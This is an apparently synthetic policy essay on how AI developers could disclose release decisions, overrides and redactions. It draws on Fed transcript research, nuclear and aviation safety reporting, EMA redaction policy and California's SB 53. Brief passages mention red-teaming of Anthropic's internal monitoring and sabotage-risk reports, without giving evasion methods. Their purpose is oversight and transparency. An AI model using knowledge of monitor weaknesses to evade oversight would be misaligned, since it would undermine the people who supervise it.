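His numerical example works well for a safety evaluator. Suppose half of all models are dangerous and half of all evaluators are skilled, but nobody knows who is skilled, including the evaluators themselves. A skilled evaluator's test always flags a dangerous model, but on a safe model it is no better than a coin toss. An unskilled evaluator's test is always a coin toss. An evaluator who honestly reports her result is right about three-quarters of the dangerous models and half of the safe ones, so overall she is right with probability

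½ × ¾ + ½ × ½ = 5/8.

Now suppose that outsiders read her recommendation and later find out whether the model was dangerous. If they assume she reported honestly, they will judge her like this:

| Her recommendation | The model | Chance that she is skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Warned | Dangerous | 2/3 |
| Cleared it | Dangerous | 0 |
| Warned | Safe | 1/2 |
| Cleared it | Safe | 1/2 |

A warning never makes an evaluator look worse than a clearance would, and sometimes makes her look much better, so she warns even when her test finds nothing. Other evaluators reason the same way, so their recommendations are right only half the time and outsiders can't tell which evaluators are skilled.

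If outsiders saw only whether she had been right, they would put the chance that she is skilled at 3/5 after a success and 1/3 after a failure. (Prat's text gives 2/5 after a failure, apparently a slip that doesn't affect the argument.) Her best strategy would be to follow her test, which would make her right five times in eight.

In this example, publicity leads evaluators to give too many warnings, whereas critics of disclosure usually fear too few. If skilled evaluators were instead perfect at recognising safe models but guessed about dangerous ones, all evaluators would approve every model. Publicity pushes experts toward whichever answer makes them look skilled, and that answer could differ between companies.

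The problem also disappears if skill improves accuracy more evenly across safe and unsafe models. With the numbers above, if skilled evaluators also correctly cleared at least three-quarters of safe models, an evaluator would be no worse off for reporting honestly in public. Publishing her recommendations would then do no harm and would help to identify good evaluators.

Prat also finds that experts conform less when outsiders are more likely to see the results, because they fear being proved wrong. He concludes that an action shouldn't become public before its consequences do. This is hard to apply to AI releases, because nobody finds out what a cancelled model would have done, and a model with a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster will usually look safe.

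His expert has one audience, whereas Tarn's evaluator would have two, the chief executive and the public. Because the chief executive already sees her recommendation, the evaluator may be under pressure to conform even without publication. If the chief executive likes approvals and the public likes warnings, publication could make the evaluator more honest, or it could push her to warn too much.

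### The transcripts the Federal Reserve had kept

The Federal Open Market Committee of the Federal Reserve sets American interest rates. From the 1970s, staff taped its meetings to help write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, while Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts all along.

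The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers could test his prediction because the old transcripts showed what members had said when they thought their words were private.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, did this first. At each Fed meeting Greenspan proposed an interest rate and the others responded, and the study recorded who disagreed aloud between 1989 and 1997. Members were less likely to do so after 1993, even allowing for the state of the economy and the Fed's inflation forecasts. Formal votes, which the Fed had always published, didn't change in the same way. This suggests that members voiced less disagreement because the discussion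 was published, not because they agreed more.

A published vote tally can also hide disagreement. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compared what members said with how they voted over the same years. Among voting members, 11.8% of stated views on the interest rate went against Greenspan's proposal, but only 7.5% of votes did. Non-voting members disagreed 19.3% of the time. These figures are corrected from the original article, which gave 28% for voters and 34% for non-voters. Meade maintains that the article's main conclusions still hold. If the 2008 study used the same faulty figures, its estimates may need revising too.

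### More preparation and fewer questions

Anyone who compares the years before and after 1993 can mistake other changes for the effect of publicity. The economy was changing, and the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly, which could have removed some short remarks. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, therefore compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings, because publication should have more effect on newer members, who have more of a reputation to build.

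The researchers used software to sort the words in the transcripts into topics. They also separated two parts of each meeting: a review of the economy, for which members prepare over several weeks, and the debate on interest rates, in which they have to respond to the chairman. The table shows how newcomers' behaviour changed relative to that of colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before publication:

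| | Review of the economy | Debate on interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | Up 48% | Up 78% |
| Statements made | No clear change | Down 34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | Down 52% |
| Choice of topics | Less like their colleagues' | Narrower |

Newcomers seem to have done more homework and brought new subjects to the review. In the debate, they delivered a few prepared remarks and said little else. The estimated chance that a newcomer's remarks signalled agreement with Greenspan also rose by about three percentage points relative to a veteran's. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in 1990, they found no such pattern.

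The evidence that newcomers became less willing to disagree is weaker than the evidence that they asked fewer questions. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's record of who had disagreed, they estimated a drop in newcomers' disagreement, but it wasn't statistically significant.

To weigh better preparation against conformity, the researchers measured whether the topics a member raised came up later in what colleagues discussed. By this measure, newcomers became more influential after 1993, including with Greenspan. The researchers conclude that better preparation probably mattered at least as much as conformity, though they don't claim that interest rate decisions improved. Conformity may also explain some of the apparent influence, because a member who sticks to the committee's usual topics will often raise ones that colleagues would have discussed anyway.

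Members could also have moved their real arguments out of the meeting. Before meetings, Greenspan visited the governors, who worked in the same buildings, to explain his thinking. But the main results became stronger when the researchers left out the governors, so these visits probably don't explain the results. The Fed also closely follows a federal law that limits private meetings of a whole committee. Tarn's executives, by contrast, could discuss T4 by phone at any time, and Ilya Sutskever's disappearing memo at OpenAI shows that directors sometimes avoid leaving a record.

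### Nuclear peer reviews that stay private

The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. INPO sends teams to evaluate each plant against standards above the legal minimum. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes the arrangement as "self-regulation through peer review". INPO can't fine anyone, so it relies on plant owners not wanting to look bad in front of one another.

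Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes the model's success to reviews that are harsh but private, and to requiring chief executives to attend a meeting about the results. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at the company's two nuclear reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units. Keeping leaders informed in this way is valuable because an AI company's board may not hear that its chief executive has overridden a safety recommendation.

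It is harder to show that the reviews made plants safer. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place calls the industry's improvement over 40 years "pretty remarkable" and gives the plants' own teams most of the credit. He is not a neutral judge, and a public regulator could also penalise the plants. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from INPO, or whether its reviews would have been gentler if the public could read them.

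Congress's auditors examined the drawbacks of this secrecy in GAO's *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors at each plant had to read INPO's evaluations and record that they had done so, but they couldn't keep copies or base regulatory action on them. The auditors found no sign that the commission was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

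However, secrecy reduced what the public learned. INPO also sent plants private warnings about safety problems. About 12 times in two years, the commission decided not to publish its own warning because INPO had already told the industry. One case concerned relief valves that three plants had set wrongly. The public could still find many of the facts in the plants' incident reports, but not the commission's view that other plants might have the same problem. GAO recommended that the commission publish its warnings even when INPO had already warned the industry.

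### Aviation reports without names

The Aviation Safety Reporting System protects the people who make reports but publishes many of the reports. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake a few weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's.

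In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a scheme for reporting safety problems. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has run the scheme since 1976. NASA removes identifying details, then adds reports to a public database. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

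Pilots, controllers and mechanics have sent NASA well over a million reports, which it has used to warn the industry about hazards such as confusing charts and procedures. The volume suggests that people will admit mistakes if they trust whoever receives the report. But an outsider can't question the person who wrote a report or confirm that the event happened as described. Reporting is also voluntary, so the database can't show how common a problem is or how many accidents the scheme has prevented.

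NASA's aviation reporting scheme is a better precedent for an AI developer than INPO. Both withhold the identities of the people and companies involved, but only NASA's database lets the public read what went wrong. However, removing names protects people's identities much less in a small evaluation team than among many thousands of pilots.

### Is a release meeting like a meeting about interest rates?

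In both meetings, a small group of specialists discusses an uncertain question with a powerful person who may already have made up her mind. If publishing transcripts made senior economists ask fewer questions, it could well do the same to AI evaluators, who are often earlier in their careers.

But Tarn's chief executive can dismiss the evaluator, a power Greenspan didn't have over the committee's members. The evaluator may therefore worry more about her employer than about strangers reading a transcript. The recent dismissals at OpenAI may have silenced some of the remaining staff without anything being published. A public record could even protect an evaluator, because a company that fired her soon afterwards would have to explain why.

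The risk of lawsuits makes the comparison with the Fed less reassuring. People harmed by T4 might sue Tarn and would want to know who had warned against releasing it, whereas central bankers aren't sued for preferring a different interest rate. Tarn's lawyers might tell staff to stop putting warnings in writing, and the Fed studies can't show how strong that pressure would be.

### What the evidence counts against

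The evidence is strongest against publishing word-for-word records of a live debate with the speakers' names attached. At the Fed, the drop in open disagreement and questions came despite a five-year delay in publication, so waiting doesn't remove the problem. No study here directly tested publishing the same record within days, but that would probably be worse, because the speakers would still work together and outsiders couldn't yet see how the decision had turned out.

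The case against publishing prepared positions is much weaker, since preparation is what improved at the Fed. Hansen and colleagues point to the Bank of England, whose rate-setters have tended to debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read out prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day, with an eight-year delay, but not of the first. Tarn could do something equivalent by publishing the committee's written advice and the chief executive's reply, while keeping the argument that led to them private. Prat's warning would still apply if the advice named the individuals who gave it.

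Publishing totals poses even less risk to candor. Prat's expert conforms because outsiders can connect a recommendation to her, which they can't do with a yearly count of overrides. However, a chief executive who dislikes the count could lower it by pressing the committee to recommend what she already wants, without changing how the company treats risk.

Publishing disagreements promptly and with names doesn't always silence people. Ellis Unger attacked the case for eteplirsen in writing, even though the Food and Drug Administration publishes its reviewers' disagreements soon after approving a new kind of drug. His was a prepared, signed position, not a remark in a meeting, and we can't tell from his example how many other reviewers softened what they wrote.

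## What can be published, and what should be withheld?

Besides candour, good reasons for an AI developer to keep part of a release decision private include staff safety, trade secrets, legal privilege, personal privacy, national security and the risk that an attacker could exploit weak safeguards. But little of this sensitive information is about who decides, so a company can usually withhold it and still tell the public who made a decision and whether that person rejected advice.

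### Six grounds for secrecy

Publishing a name gives an intruder or a blackmailer a target. The most valuable targets are people who can access a model's weights or switch off a safeguard. An employee with an open objection may also be at risk, because a foreign intelligence service looking for recruits would want to know who is unhappy at work. These risks justify leaving junior staff's names out of decision records and disputes, but they don't justify hiding the rules, which can refer to jobs, or the name of a chief executive whom everyone already knows. Technical staff do sometimes sign their work. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* alongside an internal review signed by two colleagues. But an evaluator who has just lost an argument with her chief executive may reasonably want more protection.

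A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A model's architecture qualifies, but a rule that a committee advises and the chief executive decides doesn't, because no competitor could make money from knowing it. Decision records can contain trade secrets, such as a launch date, and a dispute may concern a model the company hasn't announced.

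Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice, but not the underlying facts. The US Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that people can't withhold a fact just because they also told it to a lawyer. At Tarn, the imaginary company, privilege would cover a lawyer's opinion on whether the safety framework allowed T4's release, but not the safety committee's advice to wait six weeks, even if a lawyer received a copy. Most US appeals courts that have ruled on the question hold that a company that volunteers a privileged document to a regulator loses the privilege against everyone else too.

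Personal privacy matters most when a dispute is about someone's conduct, as in OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. It is a weak reason to withhold the decisions an executive makes as part of her job.

National security can justify withholding test results on weapons, or the fact that an intelligence agency is a customer. It rarely justifies withholding the job title of whoever approved a release. Companies are also badly placed to judge what national security requires, since governments decide what to classify.

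It is hardest to decide what to disclose about weak safeguards, because the more dangerous an override is, the stronger the argument for withholding its details. If Tarn announces that T4 has no filter against network attacks, it tells attackers what to try. But T4 is already on sale, and a determined customer could probably discover the missing filter fairly quickly. Secrecy is more useful for safeguards that users can't test from outside, such as the company's internal monitoring of a model. In either case, the reason for secrecy disappears once the company fixes the weakness.

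| Ground | Does it cover the rules? | The decision record? | The open dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting of staff | No, if they refer to jobs | Names of junior staff | Names of objectors |
| Trade secrets | Rarely | Technical details, launch plans | Also the existence of unreleased models |
| Legal privilege | No | Lawyers' advice | Lawyers' advice, including on who had the right to decide |
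| Personal privacy | No | Very little | Allegations about individuals |
| National security | Rarely | Some test results and customers | The same |
| Weak safeguards | Rarely | Gaps that remain open | Gaps that remain open |

Embarrassment and the fear of lawsuits aren't in the table, although they are probably what many companies worry about most.

None of the six grounds justifies keeping the basic rules secret, and the rules can be stated briefly. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft guide to corporate reporting from a nonprofit coalition, asks companies who holds ultimate authority, how information reaches the board and which thresholds trigger the board's attention. It also warns that readers are unlikely to find long descriptions of internal structures useful. Tarn could answer with its list of five rights and who holds each one.

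### What developers could report about internal models

For models that developers use internally, Charnock and colleagues weigh the benefits and risks of disclosing each of their four kinds of information. They count a model as internally used if it performs "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the company's core systems, even if customers can use it too.

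| Category | Examples of what developers would report | Main risk | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research; share of computing used by internal models | Competitors learn the company's strategy and may speed up | Publish after a short delay, or give summaries instead of exact figures |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human direction | Reveals working methods and may look bad | Describe uses generally in public and give details to trusted outsiders |
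| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, and how the company has tried to defeat it | Helps attackers | Redact the public version and send the rest through secure channels |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; incident reporting; who has access | Embarrasses the company, or discourages it from examining itself | Publish a summary and allow confidential reviews |

Charnock and colleagues expect disclosure to help outsiders notice risks, encourage developers to take more care, and give the public and governments better grounds for trust. They cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. This is good evidence for giving an outside expert access, but weaker evidence for publishing a summary, because nobody could have found those vulnerabilities by reading one.

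They also distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. Describing how a company trains its models to behave will generally not expose a specific weakness, but describing its monitors might. A company that withholds everything about safety because some of it would help attackers is therefore withholding too much.

For developers that won't answer every question, Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with four:

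- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones
- what safeguards it applies to its internal models
- what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has limits and that outsiders would still struggle to check the answers. They don't estimate the cost, though they expect most of it to come from setting up the system. They also worry that developers will treat the list as a maximum. For now, they let developers choose what to publish and what to share only with regulators.

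The questions do not cover who makes decisions. A company could report roughly how many employees can use an internal model, how senior they are and how it would respond to worrying behaviour, without naming anyone who can approve the model's use or order that response.

Three more questions would fill most of the gap: who approves an internal deployment, who can stop it, and whether anyone with a formal advisory role recommended against it. Answering these publicly would be safer than answering several questions already on the list, because disclosing a job title doesn't help anyone evade a monitor.

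### Ways to publish part of a record

The simplest method is to replace names with roles. If only one person has a role, though, naming the role identifies them, which is fine for a chief executive but not for a specialist. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has the same difficulty with patients when it publishes drug companies' clinical reports. EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) distinguishes direct identifiers from "quasi identifiers", which can identify someone indirectly. "An evaluator who specialises in network attacks and joined in January" contains no name, but it would be enough to identify someone at Tarn.

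Delayed publication suits facts that become harmless with time, such as a launch date or a gap in a safeguard. The company should set the publication date in advance, because a condition such as "when the filter is ready" might never be met. Delay works badly for an open dispute, because outsiders would hear about it too late to do anything useful. At the Federal Reserve, a five-year delay was also too short to do much to protect candour.

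When a developer marks its redactions and gives reasons for them, readers can see that something is missing and judge whether it should be. California's SB 53 has a fairly good rule for this. Under the text in AGORA, a developer may redact the documents that SB 53 requires it to publish, but only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

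A five-year retention period is long enough to be useful. A court heard Mira Murati's evidence about GPT-4 Turbo two and a half years after the events, so a similar rule would have kept the original documents available. SB 53 doesn't list privilege or privacy as separate grounds for withholding information, although its clause on complying with other laws probably covers much of what privacy law protects.

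The rule's weakness is that it applies only to what a company puts in the document and then removes. If Tarn never mentions the committee's advice in its transparency report, it has redacted nothing, so it doesn't have to explain the omission to readers, and the five-year duty doesn't apply to the advice. SB 53 also has no procedure for an official to approve redactions before publication.

A company can also show the full record only to a regulator or an auditor, who can learn a lot this way. In its review of Anthropic's pilot report, METR (2025) says it read the unredacted text and an unredacted draft of the internal review, and interviewed key employees. But the public learns nothing from this unless the reviewer can publish an opinion.

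METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows what such an opinion might look like. METR examined internal models and private evidence at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report opens by stating that, except where noted, METR knew of no other redacted information important to its conclusions. If it had known of any, it could have issued a "qualified" statement, as a financial auditor does. But the standard is narrow, and METR acknowledges that several interesting details supporting its main claims were cut from the published version without leading it to qualify the statement.

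A reviewer's opinion is more valuable when they can correct the company's summary. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and reported that none of them thought it met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR learned this from private correspondence, so a reader with only the public report couldn't have found the mistake. METR called the summary inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

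### One entry in a decision register

A decision register is a list of important decisions in which the company fills in the same fields each time. This is how Tarn's entry for T4 might look shortly after the release, once the committee's chair has appealed to the board:

| Field | What the public sees | What the regulator sees | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Release T4 to customers | The same | The same, with the signed order |
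| Decider | Chief executive | The same | The same |
| Advisers | Safety committee | Names of committee members | Also the evaluator and her manager, with what they wrote |
| Override | Yes: the committee advised a delay | The committee advised six weeks, to build and test a filter | The committee's full advice |
| Grounds | Chief executive thinks the test overstates the danger; a competitor is about to launch | Also, she thinks Tarn can add the filter later | Her own note of her reasons |
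| Open objections | One: did the safety framework allow this release? | The chair's letter to the board | The letter, the evaluator's objection and any legal advice |
| Review date | Board meeting in three weeks | The same | The same, with the board's papers |

The public version is short and omits junior employees' names, the description of the network test and any legal advice. It still discloses that the chief executive overrode her committee and that the board has not yet decided whether she was entitled to. When the board decides, Tarn would add the result and the date.

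For now, Tarn doesn't tell the public that the filter is missing. It could promise to publish that detail once the filter works or after 60 days, whichever comes first, unless the regulator agrees to an extension. But Tarn's published framework requires extra safeguards if a model succeeds in more than one attempt in ten, and its transparency report would have to summarise the test result. Anyone who saw that T4 had succeeded in three attempts out of twenty, or 15%, could guess that the committee wanted a safeguard that wasn't there. Tarn would have to redact the result as well, or accept that withholding the detail about the filter achieves little.

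The fixed fields are the most useful feature of the register. Tarn could leave the override out of an ordinary report without anyone noticing, but readers would question a blank beside "Override". A false "no" would be a specific claim that an auditor or the Attorney General could check.

Tarn's lawyers would probably want to delete that line anyway, because anyone harmed by T4 would quote it in court. SB 53 doesn't allow redactions merely to avoid being sued. But it doesn't require a register either, so Tarn could choose not to publish one.

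### When totals identify people

Tarn might prefer to publish totals. Suppose that it has twelve evaluators and reports that three of them objected to a release last quarter. To a stranger, the chance that any particular evaluator objected is

3 ÷ 12 = 25%.

Colleagues and journalists often know more than a stranger. If five of the twelve spent the quarter building new tests and worked on no release, and three others had openly supported the releases, only four people are left. The chance for each is now

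3 ÷ (12 − 5 − 3) = 75%.

The one person among those four who didn't object knows exactly who the other three are.

Reporting a range helps a little. If Tarn reports "between one and five" objectors, a reader who has narrowed the list to four can't tell whether one of them objected or all of them did. Covering a longer period helps more. Suppose twenty people work on the team over two years, Tarn makes eight releases, and seven people object at least once. Each of the twenty has a 35% chance of having objected, which is higher than 25%, but the total no longer ties anyone to T4.

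Tarn would have to avoid running totals, though. If it reported seven objections by June and ten by September, anyone could subtract to find that three were made in between. And no range protects people when nearly everyone objects. If "more than ten" of the twelve objected, each of the twelve had at least an 11 in 12 chance of being an objector.

Objectors are harder to identify when information from several companies is combined. Starting in January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish aggregated information each year about reports from employees covered by SB 53, leaving out anything that would compromise their confidentiality. The drawback of this protection is that readers probably won't be able to compare developers.

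Publishing only totals hides employees' individual answers from outsiders, but not from their employer. In Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, five at first gave answers that implied a higher risk, and the company followed up with them in direct messages. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed them hard, but warned that people may feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey.

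Overrides are easier to disclose than objections. The chief executive, who needs no anonymity, is normally the one who overrides advice, and the committee is doing its job when it gives that advice. Tarn could therefore publish the exact number of overrides and give only a range for objections.

### Who should decide what stays secret?

SB 53 lets the company make the first decision about what to withhold. There is a reasonable case for this, because the company knows best what a competitor or attacker could use, and it can act quickly. But it also knows best what would embarrass it, and it could withhold that information too.

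Companies may ask to withhold more than they can justify, as the European Medicines Agency (EMA) found when it began publishing clinical reports. Drug companies had to justify each redaction they proposed on commercial grounds, and EMA ruled on every one. In the first year they proposed 454 redactions, and EMA rejected 76% of them, most often because the company hadn't justified the request properly. In 172 cases the information was already public. The redactions EMA accepted affected 134 pages out of about 1.3 million.

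These figures may make the companies look a bit worse than they were. EMA counted a proposal once for every document it appeared in, and the companies were new to the system. Some may also have asked for more than they expected to get. But they would very likely have redacted more if nobody had checked.

Checking redactions takes time. EMA didn't have enough staff to meet its target of publishing within 60 days of a drug's approval, and an AI developer may replace a model before a regulator finishes checking the file. EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association, suggested that EMA check redactions only when somebody requests the document. This would save a lot of work, but readers would have to request a document without knowing whether the hidden part was worth seeing.

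Companies can also avoid the regulator's decision by omitting information from their reports. In Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy*, a senior official at the drug company Janssen advises that it is safest to leave confidential information out in the first place. An AI developer writing its own account of a decision has even more freedom to do this, which is another argument for a register with fixed fields.

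A regulator needs some supervision too. In 2014 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to explain why it had redacted reports that someone had requested, according to BioPharm International's *EMA Responds to Questions about Confidential Information*.

An independent reviewer may be quicker than a regulator and know more about AI. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public. It assessed their scope, the stated reasons, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the hidden text affected any substantive disagreement. METR broadly accepted all five, with small criticisms:

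- One of the four passages marked as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive.
- Anthropic should have labelled the fifth, marked "public safety reasons", as a matter of operational security as well.
- Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost.

METR's findings are much more favorable to Anthropic than EMA's were to the drug companies. Anthropic may have been more restrained in what it redacted, or METR may have been more lenient because it was there by invitation and couldn't overrule anyone. Five redactions at one company are too few to tell which. METR also didn't judge whether Anthropic should have included information it had shared only in private correspondence, and a reviewer who checks only the redactions will miss whatever the company left out of the document entirely.

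METR has openly described how much it depended on the companies. For its May 2026 review, a nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic redact the text and veto publication. Anthropic did neither, and its October arrangement now lets METR publish without Anthropic's permission. In the four-company study, participants chose which private evidence could appear but had no editorial control, according to METR (2026). METR also gave them a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company withdraw without publicity, and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. METR says it made these choices partly because it needed good working relationships.

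There may also be too few qualified reviewers. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version of California's bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030. The final law dropped this requirement. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the late start was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

The three options can be combined. The company would propose each redaction with a reason, an independent reviewer would publish an opinion on it, and a regulator would rule if they disagreed. The passage should probably stay hidden until the regulator rules, because publication can't be undone. But readers should be told immediately that the reviewer objects, and the regulator should have a deadline. If Tarn and its reviewer disagreed about the missing filter, for example, the public entry for T4 could list one detail as disputed and give the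 date of the regulator's deadline.
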